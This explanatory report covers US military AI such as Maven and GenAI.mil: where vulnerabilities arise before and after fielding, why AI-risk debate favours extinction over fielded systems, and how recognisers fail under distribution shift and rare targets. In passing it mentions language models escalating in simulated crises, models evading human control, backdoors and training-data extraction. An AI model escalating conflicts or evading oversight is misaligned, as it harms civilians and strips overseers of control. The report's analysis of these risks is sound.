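# Finding and Reducing the Risks of Military AI Before It Is Fielded

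## What is a vulnerability in military AI, and when can it be caught?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as spotting a vehicle in a photograph, weighing courses of action or drafting a report. The term covers programs on an office computer as well as the software that steers a drone. A vulnerability is a weakness in the software, its data or the way people use it that can lead to harm, either through error or because an enemy exploits it. Armed forces try to find these weaknesses before fielding, which means giving the system to units for real operations, because a fault that is quick to correct on paper can kill people later.

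Since a presidential order of September 2026, US agencies have used the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has become the Super Intelligence Office. The new term doesn't reflect a technical advance, as Vincent noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The administration also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.

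### The kinds of military AI

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as an image recognition project, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. For comparison, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington research institute, cites an estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Maven's models search such imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. A human analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

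A decision-support system proposes or ranks options for a person to decide on. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It puts detections, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The user picks a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using this software in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

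The Pentagon uses chatbots for staff work through GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models that opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared within days of that statement, so at least one of the two figures was out of date or counted something else.

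An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it may reply to emails or update software itself. Pentagon personnel built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks in the spring of 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular ones draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would require. Army Cyber Command has more ambitious plans and has mapped out an entire network-defence team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

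An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon can become autonomous during a mission. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024), written while Swanson was the US Army's senior official for data and software, describes a semi-autonomous attack drone that loses its radio link to jamming as it nears enemy lines. To finish the mission, it has to navigate, identify targets and decide when to engage using only the data on board, which makes it an autonomous weapon from then on, even if it is labelled semi-autonomous.

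For safety, the main difference between these kinds of AI is how much stands between a wrong output and its consequence. A reader can catch a wrong sentence in a chatbot's draft, and an analyst can catch a wrong yellow box if there is time. An agent may have sent the email before anyone can check it, and nobody can correct the jammed drone.

### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

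In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. A program for finding tanks might look for tracks, a turret and a certain length, and if it misses a tank, someone can read the code, find the bad line and correct it.

A trained model has no such lines. Engineers start with a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They feed in an image whose contents they know, compare the output with the right answer, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over a very large set of images. The resulting numbers give good answers on images resembling those in the set. The model contains no written definition of a tank that anyone could look up. Swanson lists this "black box" problem among the risks peculiar to AI.

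So repairing a model is different from repairing a program. Engineers change the data or the training procedure and train the model again. Because the model uses the same numbers for every kind of image, fixing one failure can cause another. People also learn how the model behaves on images unlike its training examples mostly by testing it.

### How much of it is in use

The Pentagon's AI office counted 378 AI "use cases", or specific scenarios in which the department uses AI, as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The count gives an idea of the range of uses but not of how many people rely on each one, and it predates the 103,000 agents. User numbers are more informative. The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel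 use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States began on 28 February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury. Defense One (2026) supports the often repeated figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, citing "more than 1,000" from the military's fact sheets and statements. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April.

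These figures count targets struck, but some accounts present them as counts of targets that AI found. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and they link to the Washington Post. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* instead summarises the Post's reporting as saying that the system suggested hundreds of targets and the military struck about 1,000. The lower figure for AI-suggested targets is the safer one to use. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the software produced during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 strikes began with a suggestion from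 the software.

The gain in speed is also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes the head of Central Command as calling the assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which took place before Maven existed. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile.

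### Hazard, vulnerability, harm and risk

On the first day of that war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, although it had long been a school, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and it remains unclear whether AI contributed. The case can still be used to distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably.

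A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, whether or not anyone intends it. SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes the Pentagon's safety standard, which defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an ..." resulting in death, injury or damage. At Minab the hazard was the outdated map entry, which had presumably been there for years without hurting anyone.

The vulnerability was that the targeting process let such an entry lead to a strike without anyone comparing it with the building as it stood. An honest mistake triggered it in this case, but an enemy who planted false entries could exploit it too. Better software for recognising buildings would not fix it if nobody checked the record against the picture. Many other vulnerabilities in military AI also lie outside the model.

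The harm was the deaths. The risk was how bad such a harm would be combined with how likely it was, which an officer could have estimated beforehand. This risk grows with the number of strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that one target record in a thousand is wrong in this way and that review catches none of these errors. A campaign of 100 strikes will then probably contain no such error, while a campaign of 13,000 will contain about 13, even though the process is equally reliable in both.

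Swanson defines risk, for the Army's AI framework, as the possibility that an event will adversely affect the Army's objectives, and adds that some potential for injury has to be tolerated. Under that definition, bombing a school counts only to the extent that it sets back the mission. For weapons, the safety engineer's definition is more useful because it counts harm to anybody.

### What can still be changed, and when

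A military AI system begins as a written requirement, goes through data collection, training, testing and fielding, and is then updated for as long as it stays in service. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), written by three researchers from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, follows an imagined system through a similar cycle to explain four classes of enemy attack. The system learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles in images. The example works just as well for a plain mistake, such as using training images that nearly all show vehicles in desert paint when the army later has to fight in a forest.

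The mistake is easy to prevent while the system is only a requirement, because someone only has to add "woodland as well as desert" to the text. Someone also has to decide whether the system should find all enemy armoured vehicles or one type from one adversary. Starck and colleagues put this choice first because it determines which pictures to collect. The requirement should also state the terrain, the sensors and what happens after a detection, since a label that an analyst will review can tolerate more errors than one that directs a gun. If the requirement omits woodland, the testers may never check it either, because they judge a system against its requirement.

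The next step is to collect images in varying light, from different angles, and in infrared as well as daylight. The gap is still easy to close at this point by finding woodland pictures. A wrong label is also easy to correct, but it is easy to overlook. Starck and colleagues point out that the volume of images leaves analysts unable to verify that every picture shows an enemy armoured vehicle, or that the collection covers the full range of types. One simple precaution is to record where each image came from and what terrain it shows, because that information is hard to reconstruct two years later.

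During training, engineers can still switch to another type of model, give rare cases more weight or change how confident the model must be before a detection appears on the screen. Every new attempt uses computing time, which is limited for an army. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, as a senior official explained in Harper's report on Maven, and secure computing is scarce.

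Testing is the last stage at which the woodland failure wastes only money and time. If the test images include forests, they will reveal the failure, and the project can respond in two ways. It can cheaply keep the model and set operating limits, the stated conditions under which units may use it, that restrict it to open desert. Or it can collect more data and retrain the model, but the earlier test results won't apply to the retrained version. Worse, if the test images came from the same collection as the training images, they will also show desert paint, and the model's scores will be excellent despite the failure.

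After the system is fielded, commanders can still issue warnings, tighten the limits on its use or withdraw it. But someone must first notice the problem, and when the system misses a vehicle, nothing on the screen shows the error. Drones carrying copies of the system may also be out of contact when a correction is sent.

An update can add the missing woodland images to the training set. It can also introduce new faults, for instance by changing how the model handles infrared images at night, and a team that tests only the repair will miss them.

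### Why "before deployment" is a moving line

"Before deployment" refers to a single date only if a system never changes. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow AI that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which does one task and stays fixed, with generative models, which produce text, images or code, do many tasks and change constantly. They argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for generative models. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a vehicle recogniser also needs new training when the enemy buys new vehicles, but generative models do change faster.

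The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that the process from a first public call for proposals to permission to run on military networks "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A product updated monthly would go through 18 versions in that time. Yet the department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release, Kane and Chaudhry report. Adoption has been slower, at least in one prominent case. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil at the end of August only after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

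Sometimes a system's model is replaced entirely rather than updated. Anthropic's model Claude supplied the language functions of the Maven Smart System until the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then told its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not yet say which model would replace it. Users may see much the same screen after the change, but test results for Claude's summaries will not be evidence about the new model's summaries.

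Agents make the line harder to draw, because people build them after the tool that makes them is already in service. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announces a tool that lets all 3 million personnel build agents without coding and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". After GenAI.mil's first six months, the Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents. The tool has formal authorisation for unclassified work, which an official described to Breaking Defense as proof of rigorous security controls for handling information. That authorisation does not show whether a particular agent estimates fuel or ammunition accurately, and the agent did not exist when the platform was approved.

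Even a frozen model can become vulnerable again when its use changes. Suppose a brigade that has used the armoured-vehicle system to tell analysts where to look starts using it to direct artillery. A false alarm that used to waste a minute of an analyst's time could now lead to the shelling of a farm tractor, and the old tests never measured how often that would happen.

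## Why does debate about AI risk dwell on extinction more than on military systems in use?

Public debate about AI risk often focuses on human extinction rather than on errors in military systems, such as mislabeling a farm tractor. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did executives of AI companies. Critics replied that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

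Extinction is the best-known kind of existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. We should check whether the debate does dwell on extinction before asking why.

### How much attention extinction gets

Extinction is a minor subject in news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage in six regions by the kind of risk it reported. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American sample, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related ones. The shares add up to more than 100%, so an article could count under several headings. Europe and the Middle East had the highest existential share, at 9.0%. One country's newspapers are a poor guide to the rest, because *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage differed by country for every type of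 risk except privacy and security. Article counts are also a crude measure of attention, since one warning from a Nobel laureate may reach more legislators than many reports about chatbots.

Research shows a similar pattern. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Silva defined AI safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and their misuse, loss of control or catastrophic effects. The share of papers on AI safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the share on AI ethics, meaning work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%.

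Few of the safety papers deal directly with catastrophe, though. About 72% of the 2,182 papers are about understanding how models work internally, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 are mainly about biological risk, deceptive models, keeping control of AI, or testing for dangerous capabilities.

Silva's count divides safety and ethics papers into 39 topics, from copyright to the welfare of AI systems, but has no topic for weapons or military use. Some papers on those subjects may be filed under regulation or robustness, but the count doesn't show how many.

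The complaint has more support in policy. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that state which dangers would make them restrict or withhold a model. According to Silva, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. Most do not include discrimination as a reason to restrict or withhold a model, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Silva sees the same shift towards catastrophic risks in laws that California and New York adopted in 2025.

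It is unclear whether the balance shifted in 2026, because Silva left out that year's papers, which several conferences had not yet published, and the news samples are older still. The plainest sign from 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. ("Superintelligence" here means AI that far exceeds human abilities, though the US government now also uses the word for all AI.) The bill would outlaw such systems, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law, but it shows that its sponsors are chiefly concerned with AI that does not yet exist.

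The question's premise is about half right. Catastrophe dominates company frameworks and some recent legislation, but extinction does not dominate the news or research conferences. Military systems are largely missing from the lists on both sides, and the usual form of the complaint doesn't explain why.

### The distraction argument

The editors of the journal *Nature* gave the complaint its best-known form in June 2023, under a headline telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That month Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction story a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation has to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from areas where they could start work at once. The fullest version is an essay in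 the magazine *Noema* by four researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Theirs is also one of the few that lists military misuse of AI among the neglected problems. Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a good deal of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

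Richards and colleagues focus mostly on the limits of society's attention to risk. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and people copy each other in choosing what to worry about. The researchers compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which societies could prepare for at great cost but mostly don't, because they judge other problems more pressing.

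Attention is finite, but the amount available for AI can grow, and in research it clearly did. The ten conferences in Silva's count published 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. Over the same years, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 and ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers might have increased faster without the competition from safety.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are also mostly different people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. This makes it less likely that safety work simply took up time that ethicists would have spent on ethics. The two fields may still compete for grants, students and officials' attention, which co-authorship data cannot show.

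The weakest part of the argument is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this claim into four supposed effects. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the authors are not all neutral.) One supposed effect is hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Another is that technology executives come to dominate policy debates, but executives also dominated such debates in tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. They also find no good evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Present failures can hurt a company's brand, and Google took its image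 generator offline when it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

The fourth supposed effect is that politicians neglect present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. This evidence is now weaker, because California adopted a law on the largest models the year after the veto and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It still shows that a government can act on both kinds of harm at once, but the veto is no longer a good guide to California's priorities.

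Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald to assess the last step, the claim that present harms lose out. Grunewald found that search interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after that spring's extinction warnings, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons also rose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because search interest follows the news, grants often reflect decisions made months earlier, and nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", while granting that there may be some trade-offs. That seems fair, though the evidence doesn't disprove the claim.

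Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the extinction statement, gave a different reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023), arguing that present and future harms share causes. Developers do not know how to make AI behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes organisations to use it before they have checked it. Their example is the Dutch tax authority, which used AI-made risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. The Pentagon's demand for new commercial models within 30 days of release creates the same sort of pressure. But even if present and future harms share causes, efforts to reduce them can still compete for money.

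### What happens when people read about extinction

Experiments can test one part of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

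Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

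The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise in the third was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

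One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Only the second experiment included Britons, so the effect could be specific to them, but random variation is the simpler explanation.

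This is decent evidence against the idea that extinction stories make readers worry less about other risks, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. The participants saw five headlines once, while the real debate has gone on for years. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to pick one. And an institution's agenda depends on its legal powers, funders and lobbyists, so a parliament could ignore targeting software even if every voter worried about it.

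The result doesn't transfer easily to military AI. Hoes and Gilardi name ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate harms that concern people most, and their article does not mention targeting or autonomous weapons.

### Why military systems drop out of the debate

Several explanations apply to military AI in particular, and most of them would work even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

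Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Research on present harms depends on access to systems in use, and such research is scarce even for civilian systems. By Silva's count, 4.9% of ethics papers and 0.4% of safety papers involve an audit. Outsiders cannot audit a classified targeting system. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that when armed forces adopt a commercial model, the company keeps its development private and the military classifies its use. The Pentagon's refusal to say what Maven produced during the Iran war fits this pattern. But secrecy cannot fully explain the lack of debate, because journalists have written a good deal about Maven and about the Israeli targeting system Lavender.

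AI law also excludes military systems. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in force, does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells the same image recogniser to an army and a police force must comply only for the police version. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

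These exemptions reflect legal limits on the Council of Europe and the EU, not fear of extinction. The Council's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, at the United Nations in Geneva. But the exemptions do shape the debate. Once the AI Act's main duties apply, providers of high-risk civilian systems will have to document them and report serious incidents, which will give critics material to study that the Act will not require for Maven.

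The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. This includes the chatbots on GenAI.mil but not a model that only puts yellow boxes around vehicles. The report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A state's ordinary use of AI in a war it considers lawful doesn't fit well into any of these categories, unless the software malfunctions.

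Another reason is the way some researchers define "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. One group of prominent researchers, for instance, defined the "AI safety problem" as the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human survival or permanently disempowers humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would prefer to count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, mainly because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. A narrow boundary can therefore leave out work that would prevent harm.

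Harding and Kirk-Giannini list state warfare among the catastrophic harms, so the harm from a military targeting system such as Maven can be serious enough to concern AI safety. But the word "future" in the definition of AI safety excludes Maven, which is already in use. AI ethics grew out of work on discrimination in face recognition, health care and internet search, and its list of core problems still reflects that origin, so it leaves out military targeting too.

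Company interests are the hardest cause to check. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and those that hope to sell to armed forces have little reason to list a customer's targeting errors among the dangers that would stop a release. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations use fear of extinction and talk of an arms race with China to speed up military adoption. Caution about an unreliable product starts to look like weakness if the danger is enormous and a rival might get there first.

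The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic is among the companies that talk most about catastrophic risk, yet it lost the Pentagon as a customer in a dispute over limits on the use of its AI. That counts somewhat against the view that concern about catastrophe is merely a way to increase sales. Khlaaf and Myers West quote arguments for racing China, but they do not show that any particular procurement decision would have gone differently without the talk of extinction. Armies were also rushing to buy new weapons long before anyone worried about AI.

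### Biological weapons and the view from "Mind the Gap"

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make the most specific version of this complaint in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that policymakers have focused on the possibility that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where a mistake can kill civilians.

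They trace how this focus affected regulation. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model was above the general threshold in 2024, so the models that armed forces were using went unreported. The largest commercial models have since passed it. But a model that recognises vehicles in drone video needs a tiny fraction of that computing power, so a threshold based on training computation will always miss it.

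Khlaaf and colleagues also describe a risk that the focus on weapons-making leaves out. Companies train large models on text and images that include personal information about ordinary people. Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes recover pieces of this training data by querying a model. A hostile intelligence service could therefore learn about individuals from a commercial product and add them to its lists. A 2024 US order restricts the sale of bulk personal data to certain countries, but it does not cover models trained on such data. Khlaaf and colleagues propose keeping personal data out of training and perhaps separating military AI from commercial models entirely.

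In 2024 their conclusions went further than their evidence. The deaths they cite involve Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza, and they acknowledge that none of these is a large general-purpose model. Their evidence on general-purpose models was mostly sales pitches, such as a suggestion that pictures from the image generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise targets. But their warning about general-purpose models has held up well, since two years later Claude was in use inside Maven during a war.

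The claim that concern about biological weapons draws attention away from military systems in use is less well supported. Khlaaf and colleagues show that rules written for biological weapons do not fit targeting software, but they do not count the hearings, budgets or officials' time spent on either subject. Even if they did, one topic can be popular without causing another to be neglected. In research, at least, biological risk cannot be crowding out much other work, since Silva found only one safety paper mainly about it.

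### The case for attending to extinction

Price (2024), a philosopher, defends attention to extinction in *Big bang, low bar* by arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives the example of an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows the danger of dismissing such a risk. Engineers feared that cold weather would make its seals fail and advised against the launch, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price argues that, with eight billion lives at stake, the editors of *Nature* would have to be extraordinarily sure before dismissing the worry about extinction as fearmongering, and that they could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

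Richards and colleagues had already objected to this style of reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal damnation, however small, outweighs every earthly concern because the harm would be infinite. Price answers that the probabilities in question are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

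The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is. At 5%, ignoring the risk would be reckless, and at one in a billion, the asteroid comparison would be apt. A survey of opinions can't settle which figure is closer to the truth. Price's rule is a test for whether a danger deserves discussion, and it doesn't determine how to divide resources between rare catastrophes and frequent harms. Price wants the same community to deal with both.

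Concerns about extinction and about military systems in use overlap, because war is one way AI could lead to catastrophe. Richards and colleagues, who think a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, warn that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could kill millions, and that a flawed, fairly stupid system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Khlaaf and colleagues point to simulated crises in which language models tended to escalate. Brauner and Chan fear that competition will lead governments to hand military functions to AI bit by bit until people no longer control them. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, describes the existential risks of military AI as "very real and present". The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. Anyone who worries about extinction therefore has a strong reason to care how reliable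 Maven is, though few of the conference papers reflect this concern.

### Where the two concerns share safeguards, and where they compete

Some safeguards address both extinction risk and the harms of military systems already in use. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and a ban on the riskiest uses, which they say include lethal autonomous weapons. An auditor who checks whether a model does what its maker says could catch a biased recognition system today and a model that evades human control later. Nearly everyone in this debate, including Richards and colleagues, supports keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

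Technical research on extinction risk and on military systems in use overlaps more than the debate suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers. It found that only safety papers used terms for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and for errors on data unlike the training data, such as the vehicle recogniser's failure in a forest. An army that wants to prevent such errors will find more help from researchers who worry about superintelligence than from those who study bias.

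Other measures reduce one kind of risk but do little about the other, or make it worse. Limits on the public release of models may stop dangerous abilities from spreading, but Richards and colleagues warn that they can also undermine rules meant to make AI transparent, and outsiders already know too little about military systems. Removing personal data from training would reduce the surveillance risk that Khlaaf and colleagues describe, but would do little about a model that pursues goals of its own. The sharpest conflict is over speed. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will decide humanity's future may accept hasty military adoption to stay ahead, but that haste is what endangers people living where military drones are used.

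Testing time is also limited. A team may have a few weeks with a chatbot before it goes onto a military network. If the team spends days testing whether the chatbot could help make a pathogen, it has less time to test whether the chatbot drops a "not" when summarising an intelligence report about a school.

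## How do military AI systems fail when nobody attacks them?

Even without an enemy attack, a vehicle recogniser can miss tanks in a forest and a chatbot can drop a "not" from an intelligence report. Such failures can come from the training data, the rarity of real targets or the way language models produce text. They cause harm when the people who check the output fail to stop them.

### When the pictures change

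Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The armoured-vehicle recogniser is an example of how this difference causes errors.

Suppose half the training pictures show enemy armoured vehicles, nearly all in desert paint on open sand, and the other half show lorries and tractors on roads and in villages. A model can learn any pattern that separates the two halves, such as a turret or a tan rectangle with a hard-edged shadow. Training doesn't favour the turret, because both patterns give the right answer on almost every picture.

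Test pictures from the same collection don't expose the problem, because the tan rectangle works on those too.

In the forest, the tank's paint is green, branches hide half the hull, and leaves break up the shadow. The pattern the model relied on is gone, but it still produces an output for every image, and an ordinary recogniser has no separate check for whether an image resembles its training data. It classifies the tank as a lorry, and may then classify a tan farm trailer as a tank.

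The confidence score next to each detection is little help, because it is based on the same patterns. Of the detections scored at 90%, nine in ten should be right. Developers can adjust the scores until this is true for their test pictures, but it may not be true for different ones.

The clearest published military case dates from December 2021, when a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target recogniser that did well under ideal conditions. After the sensor and viewing angle changed, it was right only about 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. As the headline suggests, the program's confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. This is one official's account of one experiment, but the failure is the same as the desert-trained recogniser's, except that the sensor and viewing angle changed instead of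 the terrain.

Public accuracy figures for Maven are old as well. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week into the first combat trials. In 2024, Bloomberg published figures of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, described the technology as improving but far from finished. The drop from 80% to 60% doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the two tests used different objects and images. No newer figure seems to be public, although far more people now use Maven.

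Weather, terrain and new equipment can all make an AI system's inputs differ from its training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. They contrast this with mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. The Pentagon rates the maturity of technology on a nine-level scale, where level 7 means a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

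### Why most alarms can be false

A recogniser can also fail on pictures that all look just like its training pictures if targets are much rarer in the field than they were in the test.

A hypothetical recogniser detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles as targets. The table shows its results for 10,000 vehicles.

| | Half the vehicles are targets | 1 vehicle in 100 is a target |
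|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| True alarms (95% of targets) | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms (5% of other vehicles) | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |

The software is identical in both columns. The false alarms outnumber the true ones in the second column because 5% of a very large group is more than 95% of a very small one. In general:

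share of alarms that are right = (catch rate × share of targets) ÷ (catch rate × share of targets + false-flag rate × share of other vehicles)

For the rare targets this gives 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16.

Catching more targets hardly helps. If the recogniser caught all 100, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 16% to 17%. To get back to 95%, the developers would have to cut the false-flag rate a hundredfold, from 5% to about 0.05%, or one vehicle in 2,000. Nothing in the published Maven figures suggests performance close to that.

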